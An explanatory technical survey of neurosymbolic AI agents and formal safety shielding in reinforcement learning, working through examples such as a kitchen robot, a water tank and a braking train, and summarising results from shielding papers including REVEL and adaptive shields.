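# Agents that combine neural exploration, symbolic execution and continual learning: design and safety

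## The three parts of the agent and how they work together

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. It may steer a robot through a kitchen, fill in forms on a website or edit files on a computer. The agents described here have three parts. The neural proposer, a trained network and now often a large language model, suggests an action, a plan or a whole program. The symbolic executor, which is an interpreter, a planner or a rule engine, runs explicit, readable steps and controls what reaches the environment. The persistent store holds what the agent has learned, so one task can change how it does similar tasks later. This kind of learning during use is called continual learning.

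The agents described here belong to the wider field of neurosymbolic AI. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguishes integrated systems, which build logic into a network's architecture or training objective, from hybrid systems, in which a network and a symbolic component work side by side. These agents are hybrids, as is a language model whose output a proof assistant checks. He considers an agent that writes code neurosymbolic if the system also manipulates that code as symbols, under rules with a definite meaning. A network does not qualify just because it is written in Python or because it reads and produces text. He attributes the justified safety worries about agents that write code to code that runs without a formal account of what it means.

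People combined neural networks with explicit programs because networks can handle raw input but are hard to verify, while programs can be verified but are brittle. A network can work from a photograph or a cluttered web page, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in every case. One symptom is inconsistency between runs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a general agent that used GPT-5.6 Terra and planned every step afresh succeeded in 27.0% of single runs on 169 tasks in scientific desktop software, but it solved only 13.6% of the tasks in all three of its runs. Robotic process automation instead replays a recorded or hand-written script, which takes few resources to repeat but breaks when the screen is not in the state the script's author expected.

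Another reason is theoretical. D'Avila Garcez argues that approximation errors accumulate as a network calculates, whereas a chain of rules such as A → B, B → C, C → D applies in the same way over any number of steps. This is right, but a wrong rule applies just as consistently. Rules that researchers extract from a network also match it only approximately, and he calls the degree of match their fidelity.

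### Basic terms, in one kitchen

*Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction (NSI), a method for turning records of past runs into programs. It gives the example of a household robot that has to find an apple, which may be in a closed fridge.

The state is the full situation at one moment: where the apple is, whether the fridge door is shut, where the robot stands. The robot usually sees only part of it, and that part is its observation. An action is something the robot can do, such as opening the door. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A reward is a number that comes back after an action, say 1 when the robot picks up the apple and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning an agent improves its policy by trial and error. In the standard form that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning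 via Shielding*, set out, it tries to make the expected value of the return as large as possible:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A predicate is a statement about the world that is true or false, such as is_closed(fridge). A world model is an explicit description of how the environment responds to actions. For example, one rule might be that if the robot is at the fridge and the fridge is closed, opening it makes is_open(fridge) true. *Agent2World* (2025) names executable simulators and PDDL domains as two common forms of world model. PDDL is a language for planning problems that lists the conditions and effects of each action.

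A specification is a formal statement of what the agent must or must not do. For Alshiekh and colleagues it defines a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs over time. Say that the household has one rule, that the robot must not walk away from an open fridge. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the rule reads:

G((locates(fridge) ∧ is_open(fridge)) → X locates(fridge))

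G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and locates(fridge) is true when the robot is at the fridge. So whenever the robot is at an open fridge, it must still be there one step later, which means it has to shut the door before it can leave. This is a safety specification in the technical sense, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Find the apple eventually" is not a safety specification, because a robot that has searched for an hour may still succeed. The reward above depends only on the apple, so a policy could earn the highest possible return and still leave the fridge open every time.

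### Once round the loop

The agent starts with a skill, which is a saved procedure that it can reuse. Written out, the skill for this errand could look like this:

```
for place in [fridge, countertop]:
    go_to(place)
    if is_closed(place):
        open(place)
    if contains(place, apple):
        take(apple, place)
        return success
return failure("no apple found")
```

The robot observes the room through a camera or, in the text-based household simulator that Shao and colleagues use, through sentences. It then turns this raw observation into the truth values of predicates, a step called grounding. Shao and colleagues use a language model for this step. They prompt it with a definition of each predicate, and it lists the facts that the new observation makes true and the facts that it makes false. For example, when the robot reaches a closed fridge, the model should add locates(fridge)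 and is_closed(fridge) and delete the robot's old position. The rest of the loop uses these lists, so a mistake in them carries over into every later step.

The neural proposer then suggests what to do. In NSI, a language model chooses between running a saved skill and taking a single action, based on a short description attached to each skill that says when it works. In the kitchen, it picks the apple skill. Without a suitable skill, it would have to work out the task step by step.

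The agent can check a proposed action before carrying it out, and some checks are much stronger than others. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), a symbolic engine replays the proposed action code from an explicit starting state and tests the final state against the goal. Suh and colleagues use a second network to check each action that changes something. It predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the action should run now, and it blocks the action when the probability of "no" reaches a threshold that they set on calibration data. Such a network may catch many errors, but its approval is not a proof. A shield allows an action only if it is provably safe under the world model, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. In our example, the kitchen robot has a shield for the rule about the fridge.

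The symbolic executor now runs the skill line by line. Given the same facts, it always takes the same branch. The fridge is closed, so the robot opens it. The new observation shows milk but no apple, so the test contains(fridge, apple) is false and the program moves on to the countertop. The next action would take the robot away from the open fridge, so the shield has it close the door first. Then the robot goes to the countertop, finds the apple and takes it.

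What remains is to record the outcome and update the store. *Skill-V* (2026) puts the update in one line:

L₍ₘ₊₁₎ = Update(Lₘ, Dₘ)

Lₘ is version m of the skill library, and Dₘ is a batch of experience: the tasks, what the agent saw and did, and whether it succeeded. The update may add a skill, revise one or leave the library as it was. The skills in that system are strategies in ordinary language, which the network adapts to the situation, so there is no program for an interpreter to run. In NSI, when a skill fails and the language model finds a way to recover, the system adds the recovery to the program as a new branch at the point of failure. It marks the branch as tentative and makes it permanent only if it keeps resolving the same failure. If the recovery fails too, the system narrows the skill's description so that the model will not choose the skill in that situation again.

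In the kitchen, the agent can treat the shield's correction as a failure and learn from it by adding a line to the skill that closes the door before the search moves to the next place. This fixes only the case that occurred. If the apple is in the fridge, the revised skill still takes it and returns success with the door open, and the robot will then try to walk away with it. The shield would stop that too, because it enforces the rule regardless of what the skill has learned, but only if the information it receives about the door is correct.

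### Two meanings of "symbolic execution"

In what follows, symbolic execution means running an explicit program or plan with an actual truth value for each predicate, as the robot's interpreter just did. In software engineering, the phrase has an older meaning that goes back to *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976), where it means running a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values. One example procedure computes X = A + B and Y = B + C and returns X + Y − B. Running it on 1, 3 and 5 returns 9, which tests a single case. If the inputs are instead the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃, it returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, which shows that it adds any three integers.

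Branches make symbolic execution harder. The technique keeps a path condition, a formula stating what the inputs must satisfy for the program to have taken its current path. At an IF statement with test q, it checks whether the path condition implies q or implies not-q. If it implies neither, the run splits in two, and one copy adds q to its path condition while the other adds not-q. On the apple skill, symbolic execution would leave open whether the fridge is closed and whether it holds an apple, and would follow every combination. With a world model that includes the effects of opening a door, it would find both of the skill's faults before the robot moved.

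The drawback is that the tree of paths is infinite for many programs, probably most. King also points out that deciding which branches can be taken requires theorem proving that no mechanical procedure can carry out in full, even for modest programming languages. We will call his technique path-based symbolic execution.

### The main arrangements

Researchers have combined the parts in several ways. The network may write a program that an interpreter runs. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, ABCAgent, which is designed so that later tasks of the same kind can often reuse the program with new parameter values. The network may also act under a shield, which either gives it a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. It may call a planner or solver. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model writes the planning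 problem in PDDL and a symbolic planner tries to solve it. Finally, the network may induce a world model as code. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model writes a simulator, which the system verifies before accepting.

In the last arrangement, a small model with 7 billion parameters failed to write the whole simulator in one piece when there were more than roughly eight interacting rules.

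A single program can combine neural and symbolic parts. In the programs of Suh and colleagues, code fixes the order of steps, the loops and the branches, but a branch may depend on a neural network that checks, for example, whether a menu on the screen shows a certain entry. The interpreter follows the branch exactly, but whether it is the right branch depends on the network. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of agents built around code. They value code because a machine can execute it, people and tools can inspect it, and it keeps its state from step to step. Raw perception, the physical state of the world and what the user wants are not code, although code can process measurements or descriptions of them. A proof about the robot's program therefore applies to the kitchen only to the extent that the world model and the grounding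 are accurate.

### What learning can change

On the apple errand only the saved program changed. Learning can alter four things in such an agent:

- The weights of the network, through further training. *Agent2World*, for instance, fine-tunes a language model on records of its own attempts to write world models and the feedback from tests.
- The saved programs. NSI and ABCAgent both learn here, by writing and revising programs, and so would a robot that adds a line about the fridge door.
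- The world model. The robot might find out that this fridge swings shut by itself and correct its description of what opening does. WorldCoder, one of the systems that Fu and colleagues survey, writes its models of transitions and rewards as code.
- The grounding. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), a robot that cannot identify a part it needs asks a teacher to show it one and adds the example to the stock from which it recognizes parts.

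One agent can change several of these together. The assembly robot also adds its teacher's definitions and demonstrations to its symbolic knowledge, which a logic solver uses to choose what to build and in what order to join the parts.

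## Proofs that bound a neural controller in a fixed environment

Nobody can determine a network's behaviour by reading its weights, so computer scientists have looked for safety proofs that do not depend on the weights. They put a small verified component between the network and the environment, and prove that the system stays safe whichever action the network proposes. Training can then continue without a new proof, but the guarantee holds only while the proof's description of the environment is correct.

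Most of these proofs concern control problems, in which the neural proposer steers a vehicle or opens a valve. They would also apply to a language model that proposes actions if somebody could describe its environment as precisely.

### A shield as the solution to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata. An automaton is a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them as observations and actions come in. The first automaton encodes the specification. It tracks as much of the past as the specification requires and enters an error state when the agent violates it. For the kitchen rule, it only has to record whether the robot was at an open fridge one step ago. The second automaton is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse world model that covers every response the environment might give but can leave out anything that doesn't matter for safety.

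Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, while the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. A learner controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

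The two automata define a game. On each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if it reaches the error state. To solve the game, an algorithm removes the error state, then removes every state from which the environment can force play into a removed state, and repeats this second step until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can always avoid the error state. The tank's game has 602 states, most of which are winning.

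The shield allows an action only if it leads into the winning region whatever the environment does next. Every winning state has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in the winning region always has an allowed action and stays in the region. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. A check of only the next second would miss this.

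Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

A shield that replaces the learner's unsafe choices, rather than listing the safe actions beforehand, also works with a network that has finished training. During training, the designer has to decide whether to record a penalty for the blocked action or the reward its replacement earned. If the network receives the replacement's reward, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty does not guarantee that it will have stopped by the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards.

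The experiments were small, covering two grid worlds, a simulated car that drives around a block, an Atari submarine game and the tank. For the grids, the car and the tank, building the shield took two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game, the shield did not change the score, but the agent kept both safety rules.

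### A train that can always stop

An algorithm can solve the tank's game because the game has finitely many states. A train's position and speed are real numbers, so there is no complete list of states to go through, and the proof has to work with formulas. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a simple example. A train at position x with speed v must stop by point e, the end of the stretch of track that the network scheduler has assigned to it. At the start of each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B. It may accelerate only if

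x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

The terms vT + AT²/2 are the distance the train covers in T seconds of acceleration. The last term on the left is the distance it then needs to brake to a stop from its new speed. If v = 10 m/s, A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train would cover 10.5 m and reach 11 m/s, from which it needs 11²/4 = 30.25 m to stop. So it may accelerate only if at least 40.75 m remain.

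This condition can serve as a shield around a neural network that has learned to drive fast and save energy. If the network outputs a command to accelerate with 40 m left, the shield brakes instead. One second later the train is moving at 8 m/s with 31 m to go. At that speed the condition requires only 28.75 m, so the shield allows the network to accelerate again.

The proof that the train never passes e uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the start, excludes every unsafe state and cannot be left under the world model. Here it is the set of states where

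x + v²/2B ≤ e

In every state in this set, the train still has room to stop if it brakes now. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 25 m. The model assumes that the train starts in this set. Since v²/2B is never negative, every state in the set has x ≤ e and is safe. The remaining step is to show that neither choice can take the train out of the set.

Suppose that the shield lets the train accelerate. After t seconds its position is x + vt + At²/2 and its speed is v + At, so it is still in the set if

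x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B ≤ e

The left side grows with t, so it is largest at t = T, where it equals the left side of the condition that the shield has just checked.

Suppose instead that the train brakes. Its position is then x + vt − Bt²/2 and its speed is v − Bt until it stops. Expanding the square gives

x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/2B = x + v²/2B

So braking leaves the quantity unchanged, and if it was at most e before, it still is.

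Neither case of the proof involves the network. Because the proof covers both options the controller can ever have, it holds for an untrained network, a good one and one whose weights change between cycles. Feng and colleagues write the model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and a user can carry out the proof in the proof assistant KeYmaera X.

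### REVEL: a verified shield that improves during training

Somebody has to find the invariant for the train's shield, and the shield does not improve as the network learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems with REVEL, described in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. REVEL handles continuous states and actions, and several times during training it replaces its shield with a new one that it has proved safe.

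REVEL needs a worst-case world model, P#. For a state s and an action a, P#(s, a) is a set that must contain every state that could possibly come next. If f is the network, g the shield's own controller and φ an inductive invariant for g, the agent follows the policy

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

The agent uses the network's action if every possible next state lies in φ, and otherwise uses the action of the shield g. It stays in φ either way, because the network's action has passed this test and φ is an invariant for g. Since φ contains no unsafe states, an agent that starts in φ is safe at every step.

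To find φ, REVEL uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that tracks a simple shape containing all the states a system could be in. In the simplest version, the shape is a box, with one range for each variable. Suppose the train starts between 0 and 1 m at a speed between 9 and 10 m/s, and brakes for a second. The new box has positions from 8 to 10 m and speeds from 7 to 8 m/s. It contains every state the train can reach, plus some it can't, such as 10 m at 7 m/s. If the box contains no unsafe state, the train is safe. Otherwise, the train may still be safe, but the method has failed to prove it.

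Training starts from a safe controller that a person has written and repeats the following steps:

- **Lift.** A network learns to imitate the current shield. Together with g and φ it forms the combined policy h.
- **Update.** Reinforcement learning improves the network. It does not touch g or φ, so h is still safe.
- **Project.** REVEL looks for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and that it can still prove safe.

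The last step is the hard one. A shield in REVEL is a set of linear controllers, each used in one region of the state space. The algorithm picks a region, cuts it in two with a plane and fits a new linear controller to the network's behaviour in each half. To keep a controller safe while fitting it, the algorithm puts a box around the controller's parameters and trims the box until abstract interpretation shows that every controller inside it is safe. It then adjusts the parameters to match the network better, moves them back into the box if they have left it, and draws a new box around the result, so it only has to verify a small neighbourhood of parameters at a time.

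In this loop, REVEL runs the network in the current state and checks the single action it outputs. It never verifies the network itself, which would mean proving something about its output for every state in φ. Checking one action was much faster in 2020, when the best tools could not verify even one network from the benchmarks within half an hour. Training also changes the network constantly.

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the shields perform. Let g₁ to g_N be the shields from N rounds of training, J the expected cost of a policy and g* the best policy that has the form of a shield. Then

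E[(1/N) Σ J(gᵢ)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/N + ε) + β + Lζ)

The left side is the regret, which is how much worse the shields are on average than the best one. On the right, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in the projection step and β the bias from sampling. L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost function can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield intervenes. The last term accounts for the steps on which the shield acts in the network's place, because the network learns nothing useful from them. More training shrinks only the 1/N part, so a shield that intervenes often can keep the regret high however long training lasts.

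This bound is much weaker than the safety result. It applies to the shields, but the final policy that REVEL returns also contains the network. It also makes the strong assumption that the cost is a convex function of the policy. In addition, the proof in the appendix drops a covariance term after bounding it only by a constant. That term shrinks as the shield intervenes less, but as √ζ instead of ζ, so the published bound looks too optimistic when interventions are rare. None of this affects safety, because the safety argument for the policy h uses neither convexity nor gradients.

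### What REVEL achieved on ten control problems

The tests covered ten simulated tasks, including driving under a speed limit, steering a robot around an obstacle, swinging up a pendulum and following another car ("acc", for adaptive cruise control). Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two methods that have no shield. Deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG) is a standard learning algorithm, which here received a penalty for each violation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed for safe exploration but does not guarantee safety in the worst case. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and the share of REVEL's training time spent building shields.

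| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| obstacle2 | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| acc | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

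The two baselines, DDPG and CPO, each violated safety on eight of the ten tasks, though not the same eight. The simplest road task was the only one on which neither violated safety. CPO did far worse than DDPG on some tasks, so a method that aims at safety without enforcing it can be very unreliable. The paper reports no violation count for REVEL itself and relies on the proof.

REVEL gave up little performance for safety. It matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks, and it beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself that never updated the shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. When following another car, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down first, while REVEL closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash.

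The main drawback was computing time, even though REVEL built only five new shields per run. Shield synthesis took 87% of training time on average, excluding the pendulum and car-following tasks, whose safety rules are simple. For the noisy two-dimensional road, it took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes.

The guarantee in these tests was also narrower than the general argument. For each task, Anderson and colleagues verified only that the agent could not break the rule within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ, not that it could never break it.

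### What the proofs assume and what they leave out

All of these proofs need a world model that includes everything the environment can do. REVEL uses a model built by hand for each task from the physics, with linear upper and lower bounds in place of curves such as sines. If the model leaves something out, the proof no longer applies. For example, if wet rails reduce the train's braking rate from 2 to 1.5 m/s², stopping from 11 m/s takes about 40.3 m instead of 30.25 m. The train can then overrun by about 10 m even though the shield's decisions were correct under its model. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues includes this limit explicitly. It counts the game as won when the environment departs from the abstraction, and the shield doesn't have to meet any requirements after that.

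An engineer could assume the lower braking rate from the start, but the train would then need 50.8 m before it could accelerate, even on dry days. Feng and colleagues designed their shields to relax such margins as the agent measures its actual braking rate.

The proofs also assume that the shield receives the exact state. If a sensor reports that 41 m remain when only 40 m do, the shield lets the train accelerate, and the train overruns by 0.75 m. If the sensor's error has a known limit, the engineer can add that limit to the required distance. This is much harder when the state comes from a camera image or a paragraph of text, because the error may have no known limit.

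The specification has to be right too, and it only covers what somebody thought to write down. The train's rule is about point e, not speed limits, people on the track or passengers who fall over when the train brakes. Anderson and colleagues warn that non-expert users may feel safer than they should, since correct specifications are hard to write.

Finally, a safe agent may be useless, like a train that satisfies x ≤ e by never leaving the station. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a less obvious case in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The network steers the robot along the shortest route, which runs through a forbidden area, and the shield brakes each time. Because the network keeps choosing this route, the robot never takes the safe way round. The paper's remedy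 is to penalize the network during training for unsafe behaviour, so that it learns a route on which the shield seldom has to act.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far rule out accidents altogether. This is often impossible, and even when possible it can be very restrictive, because such a shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to an accident later. An alternative is to limit the probability of an accident over the whole run. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policies.

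The proof uses a small example. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. The limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent is certain to die. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms is unsafe, while one that blocks it in either room interferes with the policy that takes it only in that room, which is within the limit.

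Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield is safe and permits every safe policy. The two results are compatible because their shield gets more information. It has a budget of permitted risk, and the agent must declare in advance how to divide that budget among the possible next states. In the example, the agent could assign all of the risk to the first room and none to the second, and the shield would then enforce that plan.

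This shield is also designed for cases where engineers don't know the probabilities on which safety depends, which the paper describes as usual. The method estimates a range for each probability from sampled data and builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the true probability may lie outside its range. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single best estimates sometimes violated the safety limit.

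### Shielding tools in 2026

Shielding has a substantial theory but is little used in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame this mainly on the lack of accessible software. To their knowledge, their program Tempest is the only tool that builds shields for environments with chance events, and until recently users had to process its output by hand. Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, so adding a shield takes a few lines of code.

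The user still has to supply a world model in a specialist language, which can take considerable effort. For a family of grid worlds, the software generates the model from the environment's definition. This makes the tests easy to run, but because the model then matches the environment, they do not show how a shield performs when its model is slightly wrong. In one of the two test environments, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, and in the other it has to avoid an opponent. The shielded agents learned quickly and had few or no accidents. Without a shield, the agent near the lava earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in, and the other agent never learned to avoid its opponent.

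TempestPy's risk threshold applies to each action separately. The shield rules out accidents under the model if the threshold is zero, but with a higher threshold the risks can add up over successive actions. Heck and colleagues object to this style of shield for that reason. If each of 100 actions in a row added an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one accident would be about 63%.

Problem size is the other main limit. Tempest stores every state of its model individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts shielded learning to small state spaces. Leaving out details that do not affect safety helps, but only if somebody can identify them. Pranger and Könighofer also cite work from 2024 that verifies a network directly and switches the shield on only in the regions identified as unsafe.

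Continuous environments usually require a weaker guarantee or a simpler model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) divides the continuous space into a lattice and uses sets that the agent has a high probability of staying inside at the next step. Goodall and Belardinelli can shield an agent that sees only images, because the agent learns its own world model and the shield samples possible futures from it. Their guarantee requires the learned model to be accurate and, once the shield has intervened, a second network to have learned to act safely. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fast-changing continuous environments as future work and describes them as a step towards shielding real-world autonomous systems.

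## Proofs that must hold while the agent keeps learning

Feng and colleagues write the safety claim about their train as a single formula:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The formula means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts (Ctrl) and the environment responds (Plant). For the train, Ctrl is the shield's rule for braking and accelerating, Plant is the physics of the train's motion, and Safe is x ≤ e. How learning affects a proof of the formula depends on which part of the formula it changes.

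The proof still holds after any amount of training if every action passes through the shield, because new weights don't change anything the proof depends on. The proof may no longer hold if one language model both proposes actions and grounds observations, because retraining it also changes the grounding.

A new program can change Ctrl. If a saved skill runs behind a shield, it only proposes actions, and the shield's proof still covers it. A proof about the skill itself may no longer hold once the skill changes. Suppose an engineer has proved that one version of the apple skill always closes the fridge. If the agent then adds a branch that searches the freezer, the new version needs its own proof, even if the branch is one line long. REVEL verifies each new shield for the same reason.

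A new world model changes Plant, which is a premise of the proof. Suppose the model allows for any braking rate between 1.5 and 2 m/s², and the agent learns that the true rate is 2. The old model already included this case, so the old proof still holds, but the train brakes earlier than it needs to. To brake later, it needs a new rule and a proof of that rule. If the true rate is instead 1.2 m/s², it falls outside the range the old model allowed, so the old proof never applied to this train.

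A new grounding leaves the formula unchanged but can make its premises false. Suppose the train estimates its position with a camera, and the estimate is a metre off after retraining. The proof is still valid, and KeYmaera X would accept it again, but the shield no longer receives the true position.

### One proof for many trains

Feng and colleagues prove the formula once, with symbols in place of the quantities that the agent will learn, and call the result an adaptive shield. The simplest alternative, writing a new proof after every change to the world model, is slow and may fail.

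In their example, the network commands an acceleration u between −B and A, but the train's actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ

The unknown θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield has a lower bound θ₋ and an upper bound θ₊ on θ, and an upper bound φ₊ on φ. It allows the command u only if

x + vT + (θ₊u + φ₊)T²/2 + (v + (θ₊u + φ₊)T)²/2(θ₋B − φ₊) ≤ e

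This is the earlier condition with worst-case acceleration and braking. The train might accelerate as hard as θ₊u + φ₊ and then brake as weakly as θ₋B − φ₊. The table applies this condition to the same train as before, with v = 10 m/s, B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s and a command of u = 1 m/s². The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| | Before measurements | After measurements |
|---|---|---|
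| Bounds | 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 1.2, φ ≤ 0.2 | 0.9 ≤ θ ≤ 1.05, φ ≤ 0.05 |
| Strongest acceleration | 1.2 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.4 m/s² | 1.05 × 1 + 0.05 = 1.1 m/s² |
| Distance in the next second | 10 + 0.7 = 10.7 m | 10 + 0.55 = 10.55 m |
| Speed after that second | 11.4 m/s | 11.1 m/s |
| Weakest braking | 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8 m/s² | 0.9 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.75 m/s² |
| Distance to stop | 11.4²/1.6 ≈ 81.2 m | 11.1²/3.5 ≈ 35.2 m |
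| Track needed | about 91.9 m | about 45.8 m |

The measurements halve the length of track that the train needs before it may accelerate. If θ = 1 and φ = 0 were known exactly, the train would need 40.75 m, so the remaining uncertainty adds about 5 m.

The proof works for all values of the bounds because of a rule about the invariant, which is now

x + v²/2(θ₋B − φ₊) ≤ e

Tightening the bounds must never remove states from this set. Otherwise, a train in a permitted state could learn something true about its brakes and end up outside the invariant, where the proof no longer guarantees its safety. The rule holds here because θ₋B − φ₊ can only grow as the bounds tighten. At 10 m/s, the invariant requires 62.5 m of track with the first set of bounds and about 28.6 m with the second.

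Besides the usual proof that the set is an inductive invariant, the designer has to prove three things before the agent runs:

- The controller always has at least one permitted action.
- Tighter bounds never shrink the invariant.
- Every formula that turns measurements into bounds is sound.

The software generates these proof obligations from the designer's specification. The paper's case studies had 32 of them, and KeYmaera X could prove 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues say an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

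### How the train learns its bounds

Measurements are noisy, so the agent cannot use the latest one alone as a bound. Suppose the train measures its acceleration once per cycle, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is 0.1 m/s². When it coasts, u is 0, so the measurement is φ plus noise. The measurement falls more than 4.75σ below φ about once in a million times, so the train can use the measured value plus 0.475 as an upper bound on φ with that risk of being wrong. Averaging 100 independent measurements shrinks the margin by a factor of √100, to 0.048. An average of zero would then give φ ≤ 0.048, close to the bound in the table.

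To estimate θ, the train compares two measurements taken at different commands. Subtracting one from the other cancels φ, and dividing by the difference between the commands gives θ plus noise. The designer writes such formulas in an inference strategy, a short program that separates what the agent can observe from the noise. Each formula requires a proof in ordinary algebra, and the software handles the probabilities.

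The strategy leaves open when to update a bound and which measurements to average. A network can learn to make these choices, and a bad choice wastes information without making the bounds unsound, as long as two restrictions hold. The network may not see the measured values before choosing among them, because it could then keep only the most favourable ones. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later cycle, because the train's later states partly depend on its earlier measurements, and a choice based on those states could indirectly favour lucky measurements.

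Each update carries a small risk that the new bound is wrong. The shield subtracts this risk from a safety budget, which starts at the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. If the remaining budget is too small for an update, the shield skips the update and keeps the old bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that with a budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts.

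This is the clearest example of a guarantee that holds while the agent keeps learning, but it depends on the unknowns behaving as the model describes. In the example, θ and φ are constants, and the shield never loosens a bound. If the brakes wear out after the train has measured them, the bounds become wrong and the guarantee fails.

A designer can allow for change by assuming a limit on how fast it happens. In another version of the train example, the effect of a slope that varies along the track replaces φ. The designer assumes that this effect changes by at most k per metre, so a measurement becomes less useful as the train moves away from where it was taken. With k = 0.0025 m/s² per metre, a value used in one of the experiments, the shield must add 0.25 m/s² to a bound measured 100 m back.

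The other difficulty is starting again in new environments, because the risk budget then applies to each episode and the risks add up. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the bound on the total risk is 0.1% after 10,000 episodes, but it reaches 100% after 10 million and no longer guarantees anything.

### Four simulated tests of adaptive shields

The first two case studies involve a train on a hilly track. In one, the train repeatedly crosses the same hill. In the other, it runs on a new track in each episode and learns how to use its safety budget. Feng and colleagues ran the second study with two combinations of terrain and sensor noise.

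In the third study, a robot must cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. It can see the bridge only when it is close and its lamp is on. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft that may or may not be following the rules of the ACAS X collision avoidance system.

The table compares an agent without a shield, one with a fixed shield and one with an adaptive shield. All three received the information inferred from measurements, but only the adaptive shield used it to decide which actions to allow. The figures are averages over three training runs.

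| Test | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, same hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, varied slopes, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular slopes, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| River | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

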